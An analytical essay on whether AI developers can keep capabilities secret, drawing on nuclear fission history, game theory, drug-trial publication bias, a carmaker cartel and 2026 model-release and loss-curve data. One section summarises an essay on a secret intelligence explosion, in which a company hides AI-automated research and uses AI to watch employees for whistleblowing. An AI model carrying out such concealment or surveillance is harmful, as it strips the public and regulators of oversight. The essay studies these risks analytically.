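Revealing a powerful AI system could provoke an attack instead of deterring one. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider what might happen if other states thought the United States was about to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning the ability to get its way in every area of power indefinitely. They doubt that AI will necessarily make this possible. But a government that expected the United States to gain such an advantage, and feared for its own country's survival, might attack before the United States could finish the system and use it as a deterrent.

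This gives a leading state some reason to be vague. Patell and Guest think that adversaries are easier to reassure when they are unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States is close to gaining it, and whether the United States would use it against them. A detailed announcement of a breakthrough could remove the first two doubts. Secrecy might also backfire, because an adversary that discovered a hidden project could assume the worst about its purpose. Patell and Guest propose that the United States make credible commitments not to threaten other countries' survival, which would reassure adversaries without hiding anything.

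Companies often decide what to reveal about their AI capabilities, even though foreign governments may treat their announcements as a sign of national power. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human players at Go. The military researchers saw private firms' capabilities as an extension of the state's. A developer that publicises a model to win customers may therefore alarm a foreign government without intending to. The developer would suffer little of the harm from worse relations between the two countries, so it has little reason to consider that harm.

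### The physicists who tried to keep fission secret

The discovery of nuclear fission is a rare test of whether people will keep quiet about a dangerous capability when no government orders them to. In January 1939 physicists learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released enough neutrons to split more nuclei, the result would be a chain reaction and possibly a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted to keep the research from Nazi Germany. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" when Szilard suggested secrecy to him, according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*.

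On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was the main competitor, saying that he might later send a cable asking for restraint. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission research and didn't mention secrecy, so Joliot had good reason to expect Fermi to publish first. No cable came for weeks, and in March Joliot's group published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

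The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and, at Szilard's urging, had asked a journal to delay their papers. Szilard's friends now proposed a formal arrangement to the French. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would share the results privately. Leading British physicists agreed, as did Niels Bohr and a competing group in Washington.

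Joliot refused in early April. He believed in open science, but his group also had practical reasons. They doubted that everyone would honour an unprecedented pact proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees of little standing at Columbia. If somebody else published first, the French might lose the credit and the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also expected private copies to reach Germany and the Soviet Union. An inaccurate American news release made matters worse by suggesting that the Washington group had already published the French result. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account, attributes the refusal to a single paper sent to a journal before all the Americans had joined, but Weart's fuller explanation draws on the French team's recollections.

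The Columbia group then released its papers too. On 22 April the French published an estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. It prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and may have done the same in the Soviet Union.

Restraint worked better in 1940, once physicists had organised it. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin proposed that American journals send papers on fission to a committee that would decide whether to publish them. Smyth dates the proposal to April, while Weart says Breit wrote to editors in about June. The committee was voluntary and had no government involvement. Breit expected withheld papers to appear eventually with their original dates, so that authors would still get credit. Germany's defeat of France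 had also changed minds. Ernest Lawrence, a leading physicist at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed such a scheme six months earlier.

A few individuals had kept quiet before then. Szilard withheld his calculations for a nuclear reactor in February 1940, and Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs few enough neutrons to be used in one. German scientists later measured carbon wrongly and abandoned it for heavy water, which they could never get enough of. But Szilard had to persuade people one at a time. In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published a crucial step towards plutonium because they hadn't seen its connection with fission.

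Private motives failed to keep fission secret in 1939, even among people who feared Hitler. Publishing first brought a physicist credit and funding, and staying quiet risked losing both to a competitor. An AI company has a stronger motive for silence because it can use a discovery without publishing it. Szilard used similar reasoning when he told Fermi that if Columbia kept its results private, it could read the French papers while the French could not read Columbia's. Fermi wasn't convinced, but a company that could turn the results into a better product might be. The physicists' failure is therefore better evidence about discoveries that mainly bring prestige, such as mathematical proofs, than about cheaper ways to train AI.

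### What Flerov inferred from silence

The physicists' eventual success in stopping publication alerted Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who wanted his country to resume the nuclear research it had suspended in 1941. According to The New York Review of Books, he noticed that American journals had stopped publishing new papers on nuclear physics and correctly concluded that the United States had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one.

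The letter may have made no difference. National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* notes that it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it, and Soviet intelligence had better information. A British report from July 1941, which concluded that a bomb was feasible, had reached Moscow through a spy that October. In National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview*, the historian says Moscow did not act on the report at first, partly because the Germans were advancing on the city and partly because Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942 after more intelligence arrived, and made it a crash programme only after the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945.

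Flerov could infer from the sudden silence in the journals that a bomb project existed, because physicists had published freely until 1940 and the missing authors were well known. He could not learn from it how to build a bomb. AI developers have kept many of their training methods secret for years, so a foreign analyst would learn little from one more missing method. The analyst would learn more if a company that normally published its models' scores on hacking tests suddenly stopped.

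### "The Chinese won't pause"

US officials often cite competition with China as a reason not to slow AI development. In 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports. He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead in AI.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a normal and an accelerated pace. Only one will be first to build AGI, and accelerating increases the risks. When the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risks, both countries tend to accelerate, even if both would be better off going slower together. The model assumes the countries have the same information, so it can't show whether hiding progress would help either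 of them.

Bessent's argument gives developers less reason for secrecy than it seems, because hiding a breakthrough won't slow a rival that is already going as fast as it can. Secrecy would matter more if Chinese leaders were undecided and American progress might persuade them to spend more. The argument could still protect secrecy indirectly, because a government that sees regulation as a handicap in a race is less likely to make companies disclose what they have built.

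Fear of theft gives companies another reason to say little. In March 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese companies, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games in which people played governments and AI companies. Theft of trained models or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events. Players risk nothing by ordering a theft, so the games are better evidence of what informed people expect than of how often spies succeed.

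The files in Ding's case described how Google's systems worked. Fear of theft is a good reason to hide methods and security arrangements. It is a weaker reason to hide results, although spies can use an impressive result to decide which company to target. Espionage can also leave the public knowing less than a hostile government does. In the autumn of 1941, Moscow had a report on the atomic bomb that British and American citizens couldn't read.

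### Chips that a company can't admit to having

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, though it has changed the rules several times. A Chinese developer that had obtained banned chips would have good reason not to mention them, because disclosing them could expose its suppliers and lead to tighter controls. Reporting fewer chips would also make its engineers look more efficient.

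The best-known dispute concerns DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. In December 2024 it reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the original export rules. DeepSeek valued the training, about 2.8 million chip-hours, at $5.6 million and said this figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Many commentators still treated it as the full cost of the model.

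Outsiders can check whether the chip-hours are plausible. Training takes roughly six operations for each active parameter (a number the model uses in processing a given piece of text) and each token of training text. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it needed about

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Spread over 2.8 million chip-hours, that is about 330 trillion operations per second per chip, which an H800 can manage.

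It is less clear how many other chips DeepSeek had. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, a more powerful chip, and couldn't talk about them because US export controls barred them from China. He offered no proof. The research firm SemiAnalysis also estimated that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips of that generation, but its count included versions that Nvidia had been allowed to sell in China. In June 2025 a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large numbers of H100s. Nvidia replied that its own review indicated that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Both had an interest in the answer, since the official was defending the controls and Nvidia wanted to keep selling chips.

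DeepSeek let anyone download and test V3, so it didn't hide what the model could do, even if it understated how many chips it had. Hiding chips would instead lead outsiders to underestimate what the company could train next. Chinese companies also have reasons to boast about their computing power, because customers want a supplier with enough of it and the Chinese government benefits if American chip controls appear to have failed.

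### What officials see before the public

The US government began testing models before release under voluntary agreements made with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The agreements gave the US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. Later that year, the institute and its British counterpart published test results for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, in each case within about a month after the model went on sale.

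Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 increased the government's involvement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the Trump administration as jolted into "an unprecedented role as industry gatekeeper". In this role, officials who test a model before release learn about its capabilities sooner, but if they delay the release, everyone else learns about them later.

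The government is also a customer. Patell and Guest note that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have received military AI awards with a ceiling of $200 million. A company might therefore play down a dangerous ability to officials who could restrict its model and advertise the same ability to officials who might buy it. The two groups may not share what they are told. Green and Long describe how the United States splits its most sensitive military programmes into compartments, so that very few people know everything about them. Even if the government knows about a capability, that knowledge may be limited to a handful of officials.

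### Secrecy by government order

Governments can also require secrecy. In the 1930s Szilard patented his early ideas about chain reactions and persuaded the British government to make the patent secret. In the United States, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order an inventor not to publish the contents of a patent application if disclosure would harm national security. A secrecy order lasts up to a year, but the government can renew it. A developer that never applies for a patent avoids such an order, though it may have to keep other work secret under a military contract.

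Secrecy that a state imposes by law, with penalties for anyone who breaks it, is a form of coordination. The United States hid its submarine tracking from the Soviets for years this way, so the case doesn't show that a company could hide an AI capability for as long just because silence was profitable. Informal requests are harder to classify. If officials privately asked several developers not to publicise their models' hacking abilities, and each complied to stay on good terms with the government, outsiders might wrongly conclude that each had decided alone.

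## Can silence last among competitors who have not agreed to it?

If only one company has a capability, it can choose when to announce it. Once several companies have it, any of them can reveal it, and the first to do so may take customers and credit from the others. Joliot's group published its fission results in 1939 partly because it doubted that everyone else would wait. Competitors sometimes keep quiet anyway, even without an agreement.

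### When each company prefers silence

In this example, two companies, A and B, have AI models with the same unannounced ability. The table shows A's monthly profit for three hypothetical abilities. B's profit would be the same with the roles reversed.

| Effect of the ability | Both silent | Only A announces | Only B announces | Both announce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brings lawsuits and no customers | 10 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
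| Causes trouble for the first company to admit it | 10 | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| Wins customers from a silent rival | 10 | 15 | 2 | 6 |

If the ability brings lawsuits and no customers, A earns more by keeping quiet whether B is silent (10 rather than 4) or not (8 rather than 3), so A doesn't need to trust B or even know that B has the ability.

If regulators treat the first company to admit an ability harshly, company A does best to copy its competitor, company B. If A expects B to keep quiet, it does better by keeping quiet too (a payoff of 10 against 7). If A expects B to announce the ability, it does better by announcing too (6 against 2), because otherwise it would lose customers and have to explain its silence. The two companies can keep quiet for a long time without an agreement, but a rumour that B is about to announce the ability could lead A to announce it too.

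When an ability wins customers, A earns more by announcing it whatever B does (15 rather than 10 if B stays silent, 6 rather than 2 if B announces). The same is true for B, so both announce. Both then pay for a launch, neither takes customers from the other, and each earns 6 instead of the 10 it would have earned if both had stayed silent. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement to stay silent would benefit both companies, but each would be tempted to break it.

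A might still keep quiet for fear that B would retaliate by announcing too. Let T be the number of months the secret would otherwise last, and k the number of months B would need to follow. By announcing, A earns 15 a month instead of 6 until B catches up, a gain of 9k. By keeping quiet, it earns 10 a month instead of 6 while the secret lasts, a gain of 4T. Silence therefore pays when

4T > 9k.

If the secret would last a year, A keeps quiet only if B could follow within about five months. A lasting reward, such as credit for a discovery, makes announcing more tempting because B can't take it away by catching up. A known end date makes secrecy even harder to sustain. If an outside evaluator is going to publish in December, A does best to announce shortly before then, and B does best to announce before A. The same reasoning applies to each earlier date, so neither waits at all.

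Silence that depends on fear of retaliation is tacit collusion, so it counts as coordination even if the companies have never spoken to each other. Fudenberg and Koh's model of the pace of AI development also involves retaliation, though it applies to silence only by analogy. At a moderate risk of disaster, firms that can't see each other's latest models hold back only because each would race from then on if the other abandoned the safe pace. Racing can also persist at that level of risk, and a firm can't stop it by slowing down alone, even though both would be better off at the safe pace. Whether an industry is open or secretive may likewise depend partly on how it started.

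### How long a shared secret lasts

A company that wants to keep quiet may still fail, because an executive boasts or an employee talks. Suppose that each company has a 3% chance of revealing a capability in any month, and that the companies' chances are independent. The 3% is only an illustration, not an estimate of how often employees leak. A secret shared by n companies then survives t months with probability

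0.97^(n × t).

One company's secret survives a year with probability 0.97^12, or 69%. If four companies share it, the probability is 0.97^48, or 23%.

| Companies sharing the secret | Survives 6 months | Survives 1 year | Survives 3 years | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 69% | 33% | 22.8 months |
| 2 | 69% | 48% | 11% | 11.4 months |
| 4 | 48% | 23% | 1% | 5.7 months |
| 8 | 23% | 5% | Under 0.1% | 2.8 months |

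These figures assume that every company has the capability from the start. If one company has it alone for six months before three others catch up, there is a 40% chance that it stays secret through the first year.

If each company had a 3% chance of revealing a major capability in any given month, one company could plausibly hide it for years, but four almost certainly couldn't. For four companies to have an even chance of keeping the secret for three years, each one's monthly chance of revealing it would have to be just under 0.5%.

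Having more companies also weakens the motive for silence. A secret shared by two companies comes out after about 17 months on average, and one shared by four after about 9. With these values for T and the same profits as before, fear of retaliation keeps A quiet if a rival could follow within 7.5 months when there are two companies, or within 3.9 months when there are four.

Real companies don't reveal capabilities independently of one another, because they face many of the same pressures. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all four have a strong reason for silence, such as fear of the same regulator. If they do, each has a 0.5% chance of revealing the capability in any month. If they don't, each has a 5.5% chance. The average is still 3%, but the chance that the secret lasts a year rises from 23% to 43%, and the chance that it lasts three years rises from 1% to 24%. Nearly all the secrets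 that last three years are those every company had a strong reason to keep. Shared incentives can therefore protect a few secrets for years without any agreement, even if most come out quickly.

One company's disclosure can also prompt others. A company that ignored its rivals would have a 69% chance of hiding its ability for a year. If it always followed the first of three rivals to speak, that chance would fall to 23%. Companies may also hurry when they expect a rival to speak first, as Buckmaster and Alpöge seem to have done with their Euler result. If that fear doubled each company's monthly chance of disclosure to 6%, an ability held by four companies would have a 5% chance of staying secret for a year.

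### Failed drug trials

Many failed trials of antidepressants stayed out of medical journals for years, with no known agreement between drug companies. In 1979 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal coined the term "file drawer problem" for researchers' habit of publishing positive results much more readily than negative ones (Sparks, *Prying Open the File Drawer*, 2009). For *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Rosenthal, the psychiatrist Erick Turner and others obtained reviews by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) of 74 registered studies of 12 antidepressants, and looked for matching journal articles.

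The FDA considered 38 of the 74 studies positive, and journals published 37 of those 38. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that the researchers thought conveyed a positive outcome, and only 3 were published in line with the FDA's view. In all, 23 studies, or 31%, went unpublished. Of the 51 published studies, 48 (94%) looked positive, whereas the FDA considered 51% of all the studies positive. Overall, the drugs' effect looked 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data.

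A drug company had reason to hide a failed trial whatever its competitors did, because doctors who heard about the failure might prescribe something else. Its competitors couldn't reveal the result because they didn't have it, so having more companies in the industry didn't make each secret harder to keep. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that the share of trials left unpublished ranged from 0% for fluoxetine (Prozac) to 67% for bupropion. This variation is some evidence against a common policy, although there were only about six trials per drug. Companies may not have been responsible for all of the unpublished trials, because it is unclear from the 2008 study whether they failed to submit the results or journals rejected them.

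The FDA had known the results all along, because companies had to report all their mid- and late-stage trials to win approval for a drug. The silence misled doctors and patients. For these 74 studies, it ended when Turner's group compared the FDA's files with the journals. The FDA had approved the drugs between 1987 and 2002, so some results had been missing from the journals for around a decade.

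New rules reduced the problem but did not end it. Requirements to register trials began in 2005, and a 2007 US law made companies report results. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) updated the original study under the same title, examining 30 trials of four drugs approved from 2008 to 2013. Journals accurately reported 7 of the 15 negative trials, or 47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs. (The 2008 count of 3 out of 36 is 8%, so the update apparently classed one more old trial as accurately reported.) None of the five negative trials of one drug, vilazodone, appeared in a journal, and the update lists no registry number for any of them.

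### Carmakers who agreed not to compete

Diesel cars can remove nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue. A larger tank lets a car use more AdBlue or go further between refills. According to the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, coordinated their tank sizes and refill distances from 25 June 2009 to 1 October 2014. The Commission found that they had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required but avoided competing on it. It fined Volkswagen and BMW a combined €875 million, as DW reported in *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021).

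It is unclear how much cleaner the cars could have been. Transport & Environment's *Das Kartell and why we can't go regulating car industry* repeats an allegation by the magazine Der Spiegel that the companies knew they needed tanks of at least 19 litres and agreed to fit none above 8. The Commission's announcement doesn't include these figures, and the Commission made no finding on whether the cars were cleaner than the law required.

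Any of the companies could have taken customers from the others by advertising a cleaner car, or one that needed fewer refills. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the agreement suggests that the companies didn't trust one another to hold back without it. BMW Group says in *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* that it consistently built tanks well above the agreed sizes and that the Commission recognised this. BMW had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it is true, the company may have given in to the temptation to compete. Building larger tanks was no defence, because EU law forbids such an agreement even if nobody carries it out, as Hornkohl and Jorna (2021) explain in *Uncharted legal territory*.

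Daimler reported the cartel to the Commission and so escaped a fine of about €727 million. OCCRP's *EU Investigating Five German Carmakers For Economic Cartel* cites a newspaper report that Daimler came forward in 2014, the year the conduct ended, and that Volkswagen followed in July 2016. The public learned of the cartel from Der Spiegel in July 2017, so the Commission may have known for about three years by then.

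If each of the three groups had a 3% chance of breaking ranks each month, the arrangement would have had only a 0.3% chance of lasting 63 months. The agreement probably kept each group's monthly chance well below 3%. But the public knows about this cartel only because it failed, and others may have lasted longer.

The European Commission objected to only some of what the companies had discussed. It accepted a standard filler neck for the tanks and common quality standards for the fluid, neither of which appeared to make the exhaust treatment less effective. By analogy, AI developers could probably agree on how to test for dangerous abilities, but an agreement on how much ability to offer customers would be more like the one on tank sizes.

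### Which abilities stay hidden

The two cases suggest that unwelcome results stay hidden without any agreement between companies, while abilities that customers want tend to come out unless companies agree to hold them back. The cases don't prove this, partly because each drug company had its own results, whereas all the carmakers had the same technology, which could also explain the difference. Cheaper ways to train AI don't fit the pattern, because companies keep them secret even though they are very valuable.

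A better test of whether silence will last may be whether a company can profit from an ability without showing it to outsiders. A carmaker has to tell customers that its car is cleaner before that can win them over. A failed drug trial does no commercial harm until doctors hear about it, and a cheaper training method saves money even if no outsider knows about it.

Dangerous AI abilities can also be valuable. Software companies will pay for a model that finds flaws in their code, though criminals could use the same skill to break in. The newsletter *AI #162* was already covering Mythos around the end of March 2026, before Anthropic announced the model's hacking ability. Software companies' demand gave Anthropic a reason to disclose that ability, whereas a drug company has no such reason to disclose a failed trial. An ability to help design pathogens is more like the failed trial, because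 a developer can sell a biology model without advertising that ability.

Even so, a failed drug trial is probably easier to hide than a dangerous AI ability. A failed trial mostly concerns one company's drug. But an AI developer can expose its rivals by announcing that its own model can help design a pathogen, because people will suspect that models of similar strength can too, and researchers can test any that are on sale. But Turner's group could uncover the missing trials because the FDA had every result on file. California and New York ask AI developers only for summaries of their risk assessments, so outsiders have no complete record to compare with what the companies publish.

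### A secret intelligence explosion

A developer whose AI can automate AI research may have little need to show it to anyone, because the developer benefits most from using it. The 2025 essay *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers how far a company could advance its AI this way in secret. The author defines an intelligence explosion as a period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that AI systems surpass humans in every interesting domain. The author thinks a secret one is "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning", and warns that the essay may not be rigorous.

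Like Kokotajlo, the author thinks such a company might fear being shut down or provoking its rivals. It might also fear nationalisation and would care less about selling its best models. The essay lists five reasons secrecy might fail anyway: outsiders can see the data centres, investors want evidence of progress, employees talk, foreign spies would find out, and training might require conversations with customers.

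Data centres are hard to hide, but the author argues that companies would build most of them before the explosion began, and that a data centre running powerful internal agents looks much like one serving weak models to the public. Someone might notice that a company had far more computing power than its public models needed, but only if they knew how much each model uses and how many people are using it. A company could also use its private advances to make its public models run on less computing power, which would leave more for research.

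The essay's starting range for the cost is $70 million to $2 trillion, and the essay gives $10 billion to $100 billion as roughly the middle on a logarithmic scale. The midpoint is actually about $12 billion, near the bottom of the narrower range. Private investors have financed projects of similar size, such as the $54 billion Gorgon gas project in Australia. A company could also raise money by selling weaker models, or by giving a few customers in fields such as quantitative finance limited access to stronger ones. These cost estimates now look low, since Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power are about nine times the top of the narrower range. Weaker models also bring in enough money only if they can compete with rivals' products, so this plan suits a company with a large lead.

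The author argues, like Kokotajlo, that AI workers would reduce the number of people who need to know. AI workers also can't leave the building, and the company can erase their memories. The company could move displaced researchers to other projects to avoid a noticeable wave of departures, keep teams from learning about one another's work, and use AI to monitor employees' computers for signs of whistleblowing. One reviewer doubted that companies would treat their staff this way or change direction so quickly. The author agreed that these objections were reasonable but didn't think they changed much.

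An employee who spoke out might not be believed, because a claim that AI was massively speeding up research would sound like ordinary hype. A commenter replied that a whistleblower would need proof, such as logs of the AI doing research or a lot of internal correspondence. A later comment was somewhat more hopeful that whistleblowers could make credible claims. The essay covers spies and customer data in much less detail than staff, money and data centres.

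Another commenter argued that competition would make a secret explosion less rewarding, because cheap models can already do much of the work of expensive ones, and that the evidence so far was against secrecy. The author replied that several companies might attempt an explosion at once, but that this made little difference to the argument. The number of companies matters more if a disclosure by one leads people to suspect the others. If each company has a 3% chance of disclosure each month, the probability that a single company keeps its secret for six months is 83%, and the probability that four companies all do is 48%. If AI workers cut the monthly chance to 1%, these probabilities rise to 94% and 79%.

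The secret might need to last only a few months. The author points out in the comments that if companies keep releasing models at the same intervals while their internal progress speeds up, outsiders will see bigger jumps between releases. Suppose a company releases its best model every six months and its research becomes four times as fast. Just before each release, its public model would trail its best internal one by as much progress as the company used to make in two years.

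## How far are internal models ahead of what outsiders know?

Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed enough dates and scores for outsiders to estimate the internal-public gap, which is how far a developer's best internal model is ahead of what other people know of or can use. The size of the gap depends on what one counts, because people may learn that a model exists weeks before they learn what it can do and months before they can use it.

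| Model | Trained or in use internally | Outsiders knew it existed | Developer described its abilities | Public could use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | August 2022 | By March 2023 | March 2023 | March 2023 |
| Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 24 February 2026 | By about the end of March | 7 April | Never, but a successor came out in June |
| Model 2 (Anthropic) | By 15 July 2026 | August | August | No plan to release it |
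| Model that solved Navier–Stokes (OpenAI) | By early September 2026 | September | September, mainly through the proof | Possibly November, as GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Model that found the 3-SAT algorithm (Anthropic) | By 16 October 2026 | 27 October | 27 October, through the algorithm | Unclear |
| Internal model of August (Anthropic) | August 2026 | 4 December | 4 December, as two scores | Not by 4 December |
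| Internal model of September (Anthropic) | September 2026 | 4 December | 4 December, as two scores | Not by 4 December |
| Internal model of November (Anthropic) | November 2026 | 4 December | 4 December, as two scores | Not by 4 December |
| Internal model of November (OpenAI) | November 2026 | 22 November | 22 November, as one score | Not by 4 December |

Anthropic gave no names for its internal models of August, September and November, so some rows may describe the same model.

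Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the dates for Mythos Preview. The company saw signs of unusual ability while it was still training the model. Before letting staff use an early version widely, it spent 24 hours checking that the model wouldn't damage its internal systems, the first time it had done such a check. Staff got access on 24 February, 42 days before the announcement. *AI #162* was covering the model by about the end of March, so Anthropic kept the model's existence private for only about five weeks.

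During that time, most outsiders didn't know that an AI model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. But Anthropic had given the model to several outside groups for testing, including government organisations, so some officials knew more than the public.

The public had to wait until June for Fable 5, the general-use version of a newer model called Mythos 5. Anthropic added safeguards to Fable 5 that block high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and gave the unrestricted version only to a few trusted partners. So most people still couldn't use the ability that had made Mythos Preview famous.

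Outsiders learned about OpenAI's September model much faster. Axios reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on a Thursday and revealed the following Tuesday that a more powerful, unreleased model had produced the Navier–Stokes proof. Anyone who judged OpenAI's capabilities by Astra during those five days would have underestimated them.

In 2025, Kokotajlo guessed at a lag of three to nine months before an announcement, and GPT-4's seven months fits that range. Mythos Preview's lag was six weeks, or longer if counted from when Anthropic first noticed the model's ability in training. Two scores for Anthropic's internal model of August became public after three to four months. So disclosure in 2026 has mostly been faster than Kokotajlo guessed, while public access has taken about as long as the low end of his range or hasn't come at all.

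The table is biased towards short lags because it can include only models that somebody has disclosed. These cases also cannot test Kokotajlo's prediction of longer secrecy about AGI.

### Why two tests disagree about Model 2

The size of the gap depends on the test. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic called Model 2 "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" and said it was a smaller jump than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. On AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. But on CoBench, Anthropic's test of whether a model could replace its researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5.

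The most likely explanation is that Model 2 is specialised. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic deliberately left out a range of general skills because it wanted the model for internal work. Gains in only a few skills barely raise an index. If an index is the plain average of 20 tests, a new model that gains 15 points on two research tests and nothing on the other 18 scores only 1.5 points higher overall. AECI isn't a plain average, but it also gives any single skill limited weight.

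CoBench may exaggerate the gap between Mythos Preview and Model 2, because it leaves out the problems that Mythos Preview solved reliably. If Anthropic had removed 50 problems that both models could solve and 100 remained, restoring the 50 would raise Mythos Preview's score to about 70% and Model 2's to about 75%, shrinking the gap from 8 points to about 5. Mythos 5 did worse than Mythos Preview even though the removal counted against Mythos Preview, so a newer model can be worse at research.

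A company that published only the index score would be telling the truth, but outsiders would think its internal model was about a month ahead when it might be much further ahead at AI research. Anthropic disclosed both results. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic may have kept the model internal because it was specialised, because it was too dangerous, or because releasing it would have sped up other developers' work.

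### Two companies publish their loss curves

In late 2026 OpenAI and then Anthropic published a measure of their progress that included unreleased models. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. If p₁ is the probability that it gave to the token that actually came first, p₂ to the second, and so on for N tokens, then

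loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

A model that always gives the right token a probability of 40% has a loss of 0.92, and one that gives it 50% has a loss of 0.69. Lower is better. Perplexity is the same measurement on a different scale, and "log-perplexity" means loss.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He admitted that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it. He proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss. Each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

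OpenAI produced the figures by testing 13 models since GPT-3.5 on code from its own codebase. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) puts the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes a concern that the shape of the curve could come from how the loss was measured. He doubts it, but OpenAI acknowledged that it had tested the models on only a small amount of text.

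Mowshowitz also called on Anthropic to publish its own figures or explain why it wouldn't. Anthropic published them four days later, on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, says he was "responding in kind" to Pachocki.

The curve goes back to Claude 1 in March 2023, so Anthropic had kept that model's loss private for more than three and a half years. Anthropic sold its models for most of that time, so it was hiding a measurement rather than a capability. It needed no agreement with OpenAI to do this, and it disclosed the loss 12 days after OpenAI's own disclosure. Some people then urged Google to do the same.

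机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, lists these values for recent models:

| Anthropic model | Month in 2026 | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Internal model | August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | September | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model | September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
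| Fable 5.2 | November | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Kaplan confirmed that the November internal model, which has the lowest loss, is the strongest Anthropic uses internally. The August internal model scored 5.9 AECI points above Fable 5. That lead seems too large for it to be Model 2, unless Anthropic improved Model 2 or changed the index after the August risk report.

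### Turning scores into months

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and it was the company's best public model when Kaplan published. The September internal model scored higher. Anthropic therefore had a better model by the end of September at the latest than any the public could use on 4 December, so the public was at least two months behind.

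A second method gives a slightly longer gap. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, pointed out the difference between scores of 186.3 and 179.4, and one commenter divided the 7 points by recent growth of about 2 points a month to get 3.5 months. The same commenter noticed that Anthropic had elsewhere given Mythos 5.2 a score of about 177, although it shares an underlying model with Fable 5.2. The discrepancy of 2.3 points equals about a month of progress, so these estimates are rough.

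OpenAI's gap looks similar. GPT-6.2 Astra had a loss of 0.761, while the unreleased November model reached 0.732. OpenAI would need about 2.2 months to reduce its loss by that much at the 2026 rate, compared with about 16 months at the earlier rate.

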